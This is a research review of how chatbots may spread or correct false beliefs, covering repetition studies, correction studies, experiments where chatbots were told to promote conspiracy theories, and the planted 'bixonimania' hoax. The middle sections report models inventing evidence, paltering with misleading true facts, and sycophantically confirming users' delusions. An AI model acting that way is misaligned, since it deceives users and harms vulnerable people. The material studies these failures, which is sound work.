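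Repetition generally increases belief in headlines less than belief in trivia. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, the average effect was 0.17 for headlines and 0.41 for trivia. This may be because researchers usually choose trivia that participants will be unsure about, while many headlines are easier to judge. People may also read social media posts more warily. The effect for popular falsehoods about the brain or health could fall anywhere between the two, since many people encounter them as neutral facts.

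The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Repeatedly seeing headlines of wrongdoing reduces perception of moral offense* (Somers, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers texted people headlines about corporate misconduct during their daily lives. Participants were more likely to believe the repeated headlines and judged the misconduct in them less harshly.

In *The Effects of Repetition on Belief in Naturalistic Settings* (2022), Fazio, Pillai and Patel texted true and false trivia statements to 435 Americans over 15 days. They sent each statement between one and 16 times, then asked participants how accurate the statements were. Belief rose with repetition, most steeply over the first few messages. Messages spread over days resemble occasional encounters with the same myth in chatbot answers more closely than an hour of trivia in one sitting does.

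The effect of repetition on belief fades slowly. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) still found it after a month. In the meta-analysis, the average effect size was 0.46 when people rated the statements immediately and 0.25 when they waited more than a week. But the decline was not steady, and the difference between a delay of a few hours and one of more than a week was not statistically significant.

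A higher truth rating does not always lead people to act differently. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who saw false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them 2.56 for accuracy, compared with 2.18 among those who saw them once, but the two groups did not differ in their intentions to get vaccinated. People may tell a researcher that a claim is true without holding the kind of belief that guides their decisions. But the relevant action for a feedback loop is passing a claim on, and Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, report that repetition makes people more willing to share news headlines.

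### Why each further repetition adds less

Most experiments repeat a statement once or twice. Hassan and Barber wanted to know what happens after many repetitions, so they showed people trivia such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy up to 27 times. Participants rated how interesting each statement was every time it appeared. A week later they rated its truth on a scale from 1 to 6, along with statements they had never seen. The second of two experiments, with 57 young adults, gave these results:

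| Earlier exposures | Average truth rating | Change from the row above | Change per exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | | |
| 1 | 4.26 | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| 9 | 4.78 | +0.52 | +0.065 |
| 18 | 4.72 | −0.06 | −0.007 |
| 27 | 4.87 | +0.15 | +0.017 |

The first exposure raised the rating more than the next eight together. After nine exposures, none of the differences was statistically significant. The pattern was similar in the first experiment, which stopped at nine exposures. The rating rose from 3.76 to 4.27 after one exposure and reached 4.69 after nine.

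Processing fluency could explain why each repetition adds less to belief than the one before. A sentence is much easier to read the second time than the first, but hardly easier the twentieth time than the nineteenth. Similarly, neurons respond less to a repeated stimulus, and each repetition reduces the response by a smaller amount.

Hassan and Barber describe the relationship between repetition and belief as logarithmic, which means belief would keep rising without limit, but each equal rise would take more repetitions than the last. Their ratings seem to flatten even faster. A logarithmic curve drawn through the ratings for 0 and 27 exposures would give a rating of 3.90 after one exposure, well below the actual 4.26.

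Hassan and Barber used only true statements because they did not want to leave anyone with false beliefs. Applying the curve to myths therefore depends on other studies in which repetition increased belief in true and false statements by similar amounts. Participants also saw all the repetitions in a single session of about an hour, and the effect might level off more slowly if the repetitions were spread over months. Fewer than half of those who signed up remained in the final analysis.

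Repetition can also make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system, who said up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. The repetition itself made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that he was trying to persuade them, so they trusted him less. When the persuasion is less obvious, repetition may instead make the source more credible, as the title of *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) indicates. A chatbot that mentions a myth in passing is probably closer to the second case.

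### The warehouse fire

People often keep using false information after someone corrects it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert used an invented story about a warehouse fire to study this effect in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994).

Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire, one at a time, and could not go back. In an early message, an investigator reported that cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders had been in a closet. Other messages described explosions and thick smoke. In a later message, the investigator reported that the closet had been empty. Some participants received this correction almost immediately, while others received it after several more messages.

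After an unrelated task, participants answered questions that did not mention the closet, such as what might have caused the explosions. Many blamed the paint or the gas, including people who remembered the correction. They did so far more often than people whose version of the story never mentioned these materials.

One possible explanation is that people fail to revise conclusions they have already drawn. Someone who reads about gas cylinders may decide that they caused the explosions, then forget to reconsider this after learning that there were no cylinders. If that were the main problem, an immediate correction should work better than a late one, because people would have drawn fewer conclusions. Johnson and Seifert found that the timing made no difference.

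Another explanation is that the correction leaves a gap. Without the paint and gas, nothing in the story explains the explosions, and people may prefer a discredited explanation to none. Johnson and Seifert tested this by giving some participants another cause, arson, and those participants referred to the paint and gas much less often. Filling the gap is harder for a myth that doesn't explain anything in particular, but a correction of the 10% claim could explain where the figure came from.

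Memory may also play a part. People can store both the false information and its correction, but a question about smoke may bring oil paint to mind more easily than the fact that there wasn't any. If so, repeating the falsehood before correcting it should make the correction less effective, because the falsehood becomes easier to recall. A simpler possibility is that some people don't believe the correction. An investigator who was wrong about the closet once could be wrong again, so people who still suspect the paint may doubt the correction rather than fail to recall it.

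### How much a correction usually achieves

Larger reviews have found that corrections work better than the warehouse experiment may suggest. *How to Unring the Bell* (Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy, 2018) pooled 65 studies and found that corrections had a moderate effect on belief in misinformation, with a correlation of 0.35 (0 would mean no effect). *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, 2020) measured the influence that misinformation still had after a correction. Across 32 studies with 6,527 participants, the remaining influence corresponded to a correlation of only 0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations.

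Corrections worked less well if people had encountered the misinformation several times, if it came from a credible source, or if the correction came much later. All three conditions could apply to a myth that someone has learned from a chatbot they trust.

*Debunking* (2017), a review of 52 samples by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues, found a larger residue. It estimated that the influence remaining after a correction was between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. The review selected different experiments, in which the misinformation initially had an effect of more than two standard deviations. An effect that large is easy to produce with an invented event, because participants know only what they have just read about it. Most people already have some opinion about the brain or vaccines, so the smaller estimate above is probably a better guide for popular falsehoods. *Dialogues with AI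 Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes the literature more pessimistically, stating that even detailed corrections rarely remove the influence completely.

For some years, psychologists worried that corrections could strengthen false beliefs. In *When Corrections Fail*, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010) gave people a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some versions included a correction. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe that the weapons had existed, a result that became known as a backfire effect.

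Later experiments mostly failed to find a backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants. They chose issues on which people seemed likely to resist the facts, but found no correction that reliably backfired.

A separate concern was that a correction might strengthen a myth by repeating it. For example, correcting the myth that people use only 10% of their brains requires mentioning the 10%. Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer (2020) reviewed the evidence in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* and found that repeating a myth in a correction did not consistently strengthen it either. They suspected that unreliable measures of belief had produced some of the apparent backfires.

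In the experiments reviewed by Ye and colleagues, repeating a statement made it seem slightly less true on average when people had some indication that it was false the first time they encountered it (an effect of −0.18, compared with 0.43 when there was no indication). Feedback and information about unreliable sources seemed to help more than simple labels, though only a few studies tested each. A chatbot that repeats a myth to correct it is therefore unlikely to spread it.

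### When the claim comes from an AI system

The repetition experiments with people described above used trivia, headlines or existing conspiracy theories, and did not present them as a chatbot's answers. The warehouse fire experiment involved an investigator. Most of what we know about this link is therefore extrapolated from experiments in which the source was human or not stated.

In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that nearly 5,000 American and British participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI system had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. This suggests that people might discount claims from AI systems a little. But someone who chooses to ask a chatbot a question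 presumably trusts it more than someone who sees a label on a news story does. The experiment also doesn't show whether the discount lasts once people have forgotten where they read the claim.

The evidence on corrections is more direct. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, participants rated news items, discussed them with a chatbot and then rated them again. The discussions reduced their belief in false items but did not make them better at recognising false news on their own. Costello and colleagues likewise found that a correction could undo beliefs their chatbots had induced. In both studies, the chatbot argued about a particular claim, which differs from making a false statement in passing in several unrelated answers.

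The user's purpose may matter more than whether the source is human. Ye and colleagues found that repetition had an average effect of 0.10 when people judged a statement's truth on first reading it, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they simply read it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether people use only 10% of their brains is already thinking about whether it's true, while a teacher who asks for exercises to unlock the other 90% is thinking about the lesson.

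This is an unfortunate combination, because Richter and colleagues found that chatbots most often left myths uncorrected when answering such practical requests. It remains a prediction about chatbots rather than a result. Judging whether a statement is true may also protect people only briefly, since some experiments suggest the protection disappears after about two days.

### The effect of one more answer

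These experiments allow a rough estimate of the third link's sensitivity, which is how much belief changes when chatbots' answers change. Suppose the share of answers containing a myth rises by 10 percentage points and each user asks one relevant question. Users then see the myth an average of 0.1 more times. If the myth is new to everyone and the effect is as large as in Hassan and Barber's second experiment, the average truth rating rises by 0.1 × 0.62, or about 0.06 points on the six-point scale. With the smaller effect that Bowes and Fazio found for conspiracy theories, the rise is 0.008 points.

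For an old myth, even the larger of these figures is too high. Most people have probably heard the 10% claim many times, so hearing it again has little effect. In Hassan and Barber's experiment, the rating rose by 0.005 points per exposure between 9 and 27 exposures, less than a hundredth of the effect of the first exposure. At that rate, the same change in chatbots' answers would raise the average rating by 0.0005 points.

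The loop also weakens over time, because each repetition makes people more familiar with the myth and so reduces the effect of the next one. A chatbot's answer could still have close to the full effect of a first exposure on people who have never heard the myth, such as children, or when the falsehood is new. The estimate covers only repetition, however. A chatbot can also change someone's mind by giving reasons, and people may believe an answer just because they trust the chatbot.

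Repetition also makes people more likely to believe true statements. It makes "the whole brain is active" easier to process, just as it does the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because fluency does not depend on whether a statement is correct. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, the average effect was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* found a clearer advantage for true statements and suggests that this may be because a true statement closely resembles the fact a person has stored in memory, which helps them recall it. A false statement resembles that fact less, and the person must also notice the contradiction.

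A chatbot that usually gives the right answer therefore strengthens true beliefs more often than false ones, but the difference in belief is proportionally smaller than the difference in repetition. Suppose someone who has heard neither claim receives ten answers, eight with the truth and two with the myth. If belief follows Hassan and Barber's logarithmic curve, it rises in proportion to the logarithm of one plus the number of exposures. Belief in the truth then rises by ln 9, or 2.2 units, and belief in the myth by ln 3, or 1.1 units, so the increase is only twice as large for the truth even though it appears four times as often.

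By the same arithmetic, repeating the truth has more effect than repeating the myth when the myth is more familiar. If someone has heard the 10% claim 20 times and its refutation once, one more exposure to the refutation would raise their belief in it nearly nine times as much as one more exposure to the myth would raise their belief in the myth. This assumes that people update the two beliefs separately. In practice, a good refutation should also reduce belief in the myth, which would increase the refutation's advantage.

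## Chatbots instructed to argue for or against conspiracy theories

A chatbot can give reasons for a claim and answer a particular person's objections. The best evidence on how much this changes people's beliefs comes from experiments on conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful people.

Costello and colleagues ran four such experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to either promote or refute the theory. Participants typically sent four or five messages over five to ten minutes, then rated the theory again. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An automated fact-check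 classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and initially rated their belief at 49. After GPT-4o gave them made-up evidence for the theory, the rating rose to 99. It fell to 10 after a second conversation in which the chatbot corrected what it had said in the first, though most participants' ratings changed much less.

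### How far belief moved

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. On average, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second experiment used the ordinary version of GPT-4o and found very similar results. The safeguards made little difference because the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

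| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | Claims rated false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

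In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory, a difference that the averages don't show. Refutation moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7% that far. Promotion more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it.

None of the experiments had a control group that talked about something else. Costello and colleagues relied instead on earlier studies in which such conversations barely changed belief. The lack of a control group doesn't affect the comparison between chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories and chatbots that refuted them. In the first experiment, people in those two conditions ended up about 26 points apart.

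One conversation with GPT-4o moved participants' belief in conspiracy theories they had named, and so already knew, by 12–14% of the scale. This is about as much as a first exposure to new trivia moved belief in Hassan and Barber's experiment. Argument may therefore still change belief in an old myth when further repetition has little effect. However, the two experiments used different scales, and people who are unsure are probably easier to move than people who have made up their minds.

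### Trust in a chatbot that misleads

In the first experiment, participants trusted generative AI more even after it had misled them. Their trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 when it refuted one. Participants also rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the promoting chatbot was agreeing with them to some extent.

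It is less clear that promotion earns *more* trust than refutation. Promotion's advantage was small in the first experiment and not quite significant in the second, and a comparison pooled across all four experiments favours refutation.

Greater trust in AI could in principle make the next conversation more persuasive. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, and the gap between promotion and refutation was 5.4 points wider for each additional standard deviation of trust. Trust rose by about a third of a standard deviation after a misleading conversation. If trust makes people easier to persuade, that increase would widen the gap by less than 2 points, and it would also make a later correction more effective. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, which is mildly reassuring.

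### Correcting the chatbot's claims

Costello and colleagues could not ethically leave people with beliefs that a chatbot had just given them. After a chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory, they told participants that it had probably used false information. A second chatbot, which had the full transcript, then rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving people slightly more sceptical than when they started.

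The correction worked better than one would expect from the continued influence effect, but the conditions were close to ideal. It came within minutes, exposed the source as unreliable, and addressed each false claim in turn. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get a similar correction. The experiments also do not show how well a correction works after the person has believed the theory for a month.

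### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued against a conspiracy theory, it lowered belief by 11 points, about as much as before, but when it argued for one, it raised belief only about a third as much as before.

Part of the loss came from the about 15% of conversations in which the chatbot failed to promote the theory, often because it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the chatbot complied, promotion had only 64% of its effect in the second experiment.

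The researchers changed two things at once, so the effect of the request for accuracy alone is unclear. Because ordinary users rarely tell a chatbot that it may lie, the chatbot they use may be more like the one in the third experiment than those in the first two.

Belief rose by 4.6 points even though the fact-checker rated only 5.9% of the promoting chatbot's claims as false. The chatbot could mislead with accurate statements by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would have explained them, a practice known as paltering. Someone who checked such a text sentence by sentence would find few errors, although its conclusion was false.

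GPT-5.2 behaved in much the same way without any request for accuracy. In the fourth experiment, when instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed the same instructions. All four models have since been superseded, so the ranking is of little use now. But the result shows that a capable model can resist such instructions, and that not all leading developers had made theirs do so.

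### What people were willing to post

The fourth experiment is the most informative about the feedback loop as a whole, because a belief can reach a later model through the web only if someone writes it down. Its 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and rated how likely they would be to share each one. Five language models scored the posts for their stance, and their scores agreed well with a researcher's coding. Costello and colleagues counted participants as willing to spread the theory if their post supported it and they rated their likelihood of sharing it above 50 out of 100.

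After chatbots argued against conspiracy theories, the share of participants willing to publish a supporting post fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish an opposing one rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theories had a much smaller effect. The share willing to publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2 it fell by 20.8 points, because the model mostly refuted the theories even when instructed to promote them.

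This allows a rough comparison of the fourth link, from belief to text, in the two directions. When Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for conspiracy theories, belief rose by an average of 20 points and supporting posts by 7 percentage points, or about 0.35 percentage points for each point of belief. When the same three models argued against them, belief fell by about 20 points. If the overall fall of 24 percentage points in supporting posts applies to these models, posts fell by 1.2 percentage points for each point of belief, more than three times as much.

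People post less when they doubt a theory, but hardly any more when they believe it. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because sharing falsehoods can damage a person's reputation, so people are careful about claims that might be false. Their data fit this explanation. Refutation made people less willing to spread the theory even when it had not reduced their own belief in it, apparently because they had learned that there were good arguments against it.

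This asymmetry may not hold outside the experiment. Nobody published anything, although earlier research has found that stated willingness to share predicts real sharing fairly well. The participants were unsure of their theories, and committed believers may post more freely. The result is also an average, and a few prolific posters who differ from it could put more text on the web than everyone else combined. Finally, the experiment covers only people who write their own posts, not those who paste a chatbot's text onto a website.

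### Does refutation last?

The experiments with uncertain people followed a better-known study of believers. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain what convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds, tailoring its replies to their reasons. A control group talked to the chatbot about an unrelated subject.

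Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. A 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on the scale, so many participants remained believers. The effect was still very large for a brief intervention, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two experiments. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not mentioned also fell. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true and none as false.

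In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the study. Meagan Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a news release from the journal's publisher, explains that the screening of participants did not match the published description and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The reduction in belief was still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The errors look like poor record-keeping, and the main finding seems to hold.

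In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two further experiments, with 2,193 people, to test which parts of the method matter. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Refutation still worked when they told participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds, when they presented the exchange as a debate, and when the chatbot's replies were half as long. It also worked when they instructed the chatbot to inform rather than persuade, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. It was substantially weaker only when they instructed the chatbot to argue without facts or evidence.

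These results make the research more relevant to everyday use, where someone may read only one answer about a conspiracy theory, from a chatbot that was not instructed to persuade them. One such answer seems to be enough to change their belief if it contains good evidence.

Many conspiracy theories start just after a dramatic event, when evidence is scarce. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments held soon after the 2024 attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. In the days after the first attempt on Trump, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Short conversations with a model still reduced belief in the new theories. A model can apparently be useful without a large literature of refutations, but it must avoid repeating the first rumours it retrieves.

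No comparable figure exists for how long the effect of promotion lasts. Costello and colleagues corrected everyone straight away, so the finding that promotion and refutation are about equally strong applies only to the minutes after a conversation.

### How often chatbots confirm false beliefs unprompted

In the experiments on promotion, researchers told the chatbot to mislead. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary conversations instead. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

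The researchers were studying "disempowerment", which includes conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. To protect privacy, they used language models to read the conversations. One model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, a case was severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. More than 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard when there are only four levels.

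Claude showed severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076% of the conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. The second figure is probably too low, because Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation and could not tell what people did later.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at 100 million chatbot conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. At the same volume, 48,000 conversations a day would show signs that someone had adopted a false belief. These totals assume that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users, which may well be wrong.

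The percentages also depend on the denominator. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, where conspiracy theories rarely come up. If only one conversation in 100 gave Claude an opportunity to confirm a delusion or a conspiracy theory, the same number of severe cases would be 7.6% of those opportunities. Nobody has measured how many opportunities there were, but the rate per opportunity is the one that matters to someone who holds such a belief.

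Most of the distortion came from sycophantic validation, in which Claude agreed emphatically with what the user already thought. Outright fabrication was rare. The user typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and the conversation escalated. People gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they had adopted a false belief. Training a model directly on such ratings could therefore reward it for misleading people. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during post-training, it neither encouraged nor discouraged the harmful answers much.

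Few of these false beliefs were popular falsehoods. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling, and the severe cases included people who believed they were prophets or that their colleagues were spying on them. Such beliefs differ from one user to the next, so they are unlikely to spread as a single claim. Exceptions included a group of conversations in which Claude endorsed false claims about vaccines and HIV. Some users who had adopted false beliefs also wrote documents or prepared public announcements, which is one way a private delusion can become public text.

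A chatbot that goes along with the myth that people use only 10% of their brains would probably count as a mild or moderate case. The rate of severe cases is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots go along with everyday myths. The tests by Richter and colleagues are more relevant to those myths, even though their questions were artificial. In these tests, chatbots often left a teacher's false assumption uncorrected.

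The risk is much higher for some users. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took real chat histories from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm, and had newer models reply at each point. GPT-5.4 showed behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing them, in 15.6% of its replies. The original chatbots had done so in 86.2%, but the researchers had chosen those passages because they were harmful. GPT-4o did so in 50.3% when rerun on the same histories, which is a fairer comparison. GPT-5.4 got worse as the researchers gave it more of the earlier conversation, so short tests may miss some of the problem.

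### Which way the link runs

Together, the experiments show that what a chatbot argues can strongly affect belief in either direction. Its overall influence on a conspiracy theory therefore depends on which side it usually takes. Suppose that it promotes the theory in a share *p* of its conversations with unsure people and refutes it in the rest. Using the results of the first experiment, the average change in belief is:

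13.6 × *p* − 12.1 × (1 − *p*)

This is zero when *p* is 47%, and below that the chatbot reduces belief on balance. For supporting posts, the break-even value is higher, at 77%, using the rough figures of 7 and 24 percentage points.

Chatbots are probably on the safe side of both thresholds for well-known theories. Even in the harder test by Sathyanathan and colleagues, reasoning models rejected most false claims, and leaving a claim unchallenged is milder than promoting it. But the models rejected fewer claims when the user insisted most strongly, and people who insist often already believe. A sycophantic chatbot could refute a theory for sceptics and support it for believers. Average belief might then stay the same while the two groups moved further apart.

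A chatbot that by default refutes a theory also weakens the feedback loop, because an increase in believers leads to more questions and therefore more corrections. Suppose a film makes 10 percentage points more people believe a theory, half of them ask a chatbot about it, and refutation removes a fifth of the belief among those who ask. This reduces the film's effect by 1 point, a feedback gain of −0.1.

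A company that builds a service on someone else's model writes instructions that its users normally don't see. These instructions can change the model's default response to conspiracy theories without any change in the training corpus or on the web. Three of the four leading models that Costello and colleagues tested would promote a conspiracy theory when instructed to in this way.

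## Bixonimania and false news: what chatbots pick up from the live web

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested how chatbots answer when web pages describe a disease that doesn't exist. In early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition that supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much exposure to blue light from screens. She wanted to show her students how a chatbot could present a passing mention online as medical fact.

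### From a blog to a medical journal

The team published its first blog posts about bixonimania on Medium in mid-March 2024. On 13 April, according to KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". The same day, Google's Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light", according to NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition*.

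Neither chatbot could have found a scientific paper about bixonimania at that point. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), has a submission date of 15 April and appeared online on 26 April. It is a preprint, a research report that has not been peer reviewed. A second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), followed on 6 May. KevinMD dates the team's paper to 15 March, but that date fits the blog posts better.

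The team filled both preprints with jokes so that any attentive reader would recognize them as fake. All the authors are fictional, and the first author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The listed funder is the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". The first preprint states that "this entire paper is made up", and the second describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". The wavelengths given for blue light actually run from green to red.

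The most obvious jokes are in the body of the papers. The abstract of the first preprint states in a serious tone that bixonimania affects about 1 in 90,000 people. A chatbot's search tool may pass only an abstract or a short extract to the model, so some chatbots may never have received the warnings in the body.

NDTV reports that Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also gave the figure of 1 in 90,000, while ChatGPT told users which symptoms to look for. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described the symptoms without naming the disease, the chatbots first suggested common causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

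The invented disease entered the peer-reviewed literature on 27 November 2024, when the journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). The study covered 250 patients at a hospital in India who had dark circles around their eyes. It described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second preprint.

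The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The *Retraction* notice (2026) attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", and adds that the authors disagree with the decision. *Nature* published a report on the experiment on 7 April, and three days later the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

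Chatbots changed their answers about bixonimania after Osmanovic Thunström publicised the experiment, according to NDTV. Google said that Gemini's original answer reflected an earlier model. Better models may be part of the reason, but a search for bixonimania now also returns news reports about the hoax and, according to Smithsonian magazine, a Wikipedia page. A chatbot could get the answer right by summarising these pages, even if it were no better at spotting jokes than Copilot was in 2024.

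### Which links the experiment observed

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Blog posts to chatbots | Copilot and Gemini described the disease within about a month | Answers observed, source inferred |
| First preprint to Perplexity | Both gave the figure of 1 in 90,000 | Inferred |
| Second preprint to journal article | The article cites the preprint | Observed |
| Chatbot to journal article | A general rise in fake references | Inferred |
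| Journal article to later chatbot answers | Osmanovic Thunström's explanation | Inferred |

Copilot may not have read anything about bixonimania before it called the disease intriguing and rare. Chatbots often go along with a false assumption in a question, and a user who asks about "bixonimania" implies that it exists. But according to Smithsonian magazine, chatbots gave some of the answers in response to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Those questions didn't mention the invented word, so the chatbots must have got it from somewhere else.

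Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training. In Scientific American, she describes how developers train models on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Training could explain some later answers, but the April 2024 answers almost certainly came from live search, because a blog post would have had only four weeks to enter the archive, then a training corpus, and then a finished model.

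Perplexity gave the same figure as the first preprint, which suggests that it may have drawn on the preprint. But one of the earlier blog posts, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", may have contained the same figure.

The link from chatbots to the journal article is the weakest. NDTV presents the citation as a sign that researchers rely on AI-generated references. Osmanovic Thunström also suspects that academics increasingly use AI without reading the sources, but she bases this on the growing number of fake references in papers generally. Banchhor and colleagues could have found the preprint through an ordinary search, because its title contains both "blue light" and the medical term for dark circles. The preprint also suited their results, in which patients with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time a day and those with severe ones averaged 6.6 hours.

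If the authors found the preprint themselves, the experiment shows that material from the planted pages reached chatbots and a journal separately, but it doesn't show a feedback loop.

### How a chatbot's answer can return through search

The retrieval loop has six steps:

1. A user asks a question, and the chatbot turns it into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine looks for matching pages in its index, the stored record of pages it has visited, and ranks them.
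3. The chatbot's software takes passages from the highest-ranked pages and places them in front of the model along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer based on the question, the passages and what it learned in training.
5. Someone publishes the answer, or an article based on it, and the search engine adds that page to its index.
6. Another user asks a similar question, and the search returns the new page as well as the old ones.

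After one turn of the loop, the model has two pages making the same claim instead of one. They look like independent confirmation, although the second only repeats the first.

A new page matters more when few other pages cover the same topic. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for search terms that return few or no relevant results. Bixonimania was an extreme case because the team had created both the word and every page about it.

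Suppose that a search returns a random selection of the relevant pages. If F of them repeat a false claim and T contradict it, the expected share of false pages in the results is:

F ÷ (F + T)

If the only pages about a claim are two false blog posts, the share of pages supporting it is 100%. If 1,000 pages discuss the 10% myth and 300 of them support it, the share is 30%, and two more supporting pages raise it by only 0.14 percentage points.

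By the same arithmetic, a data void is easy to correct once someone notices it. One accurate page lowers the false share for bixonimania from 100% to 67%, and ten lower it to 17%. Real search engines also rank pages, so a report in *Nature* would probably count for more than a page on Medium. But people may not notice an error for a long time. The article in *Cureus* stood for 16 months, even though the preprint it cited was a joke.

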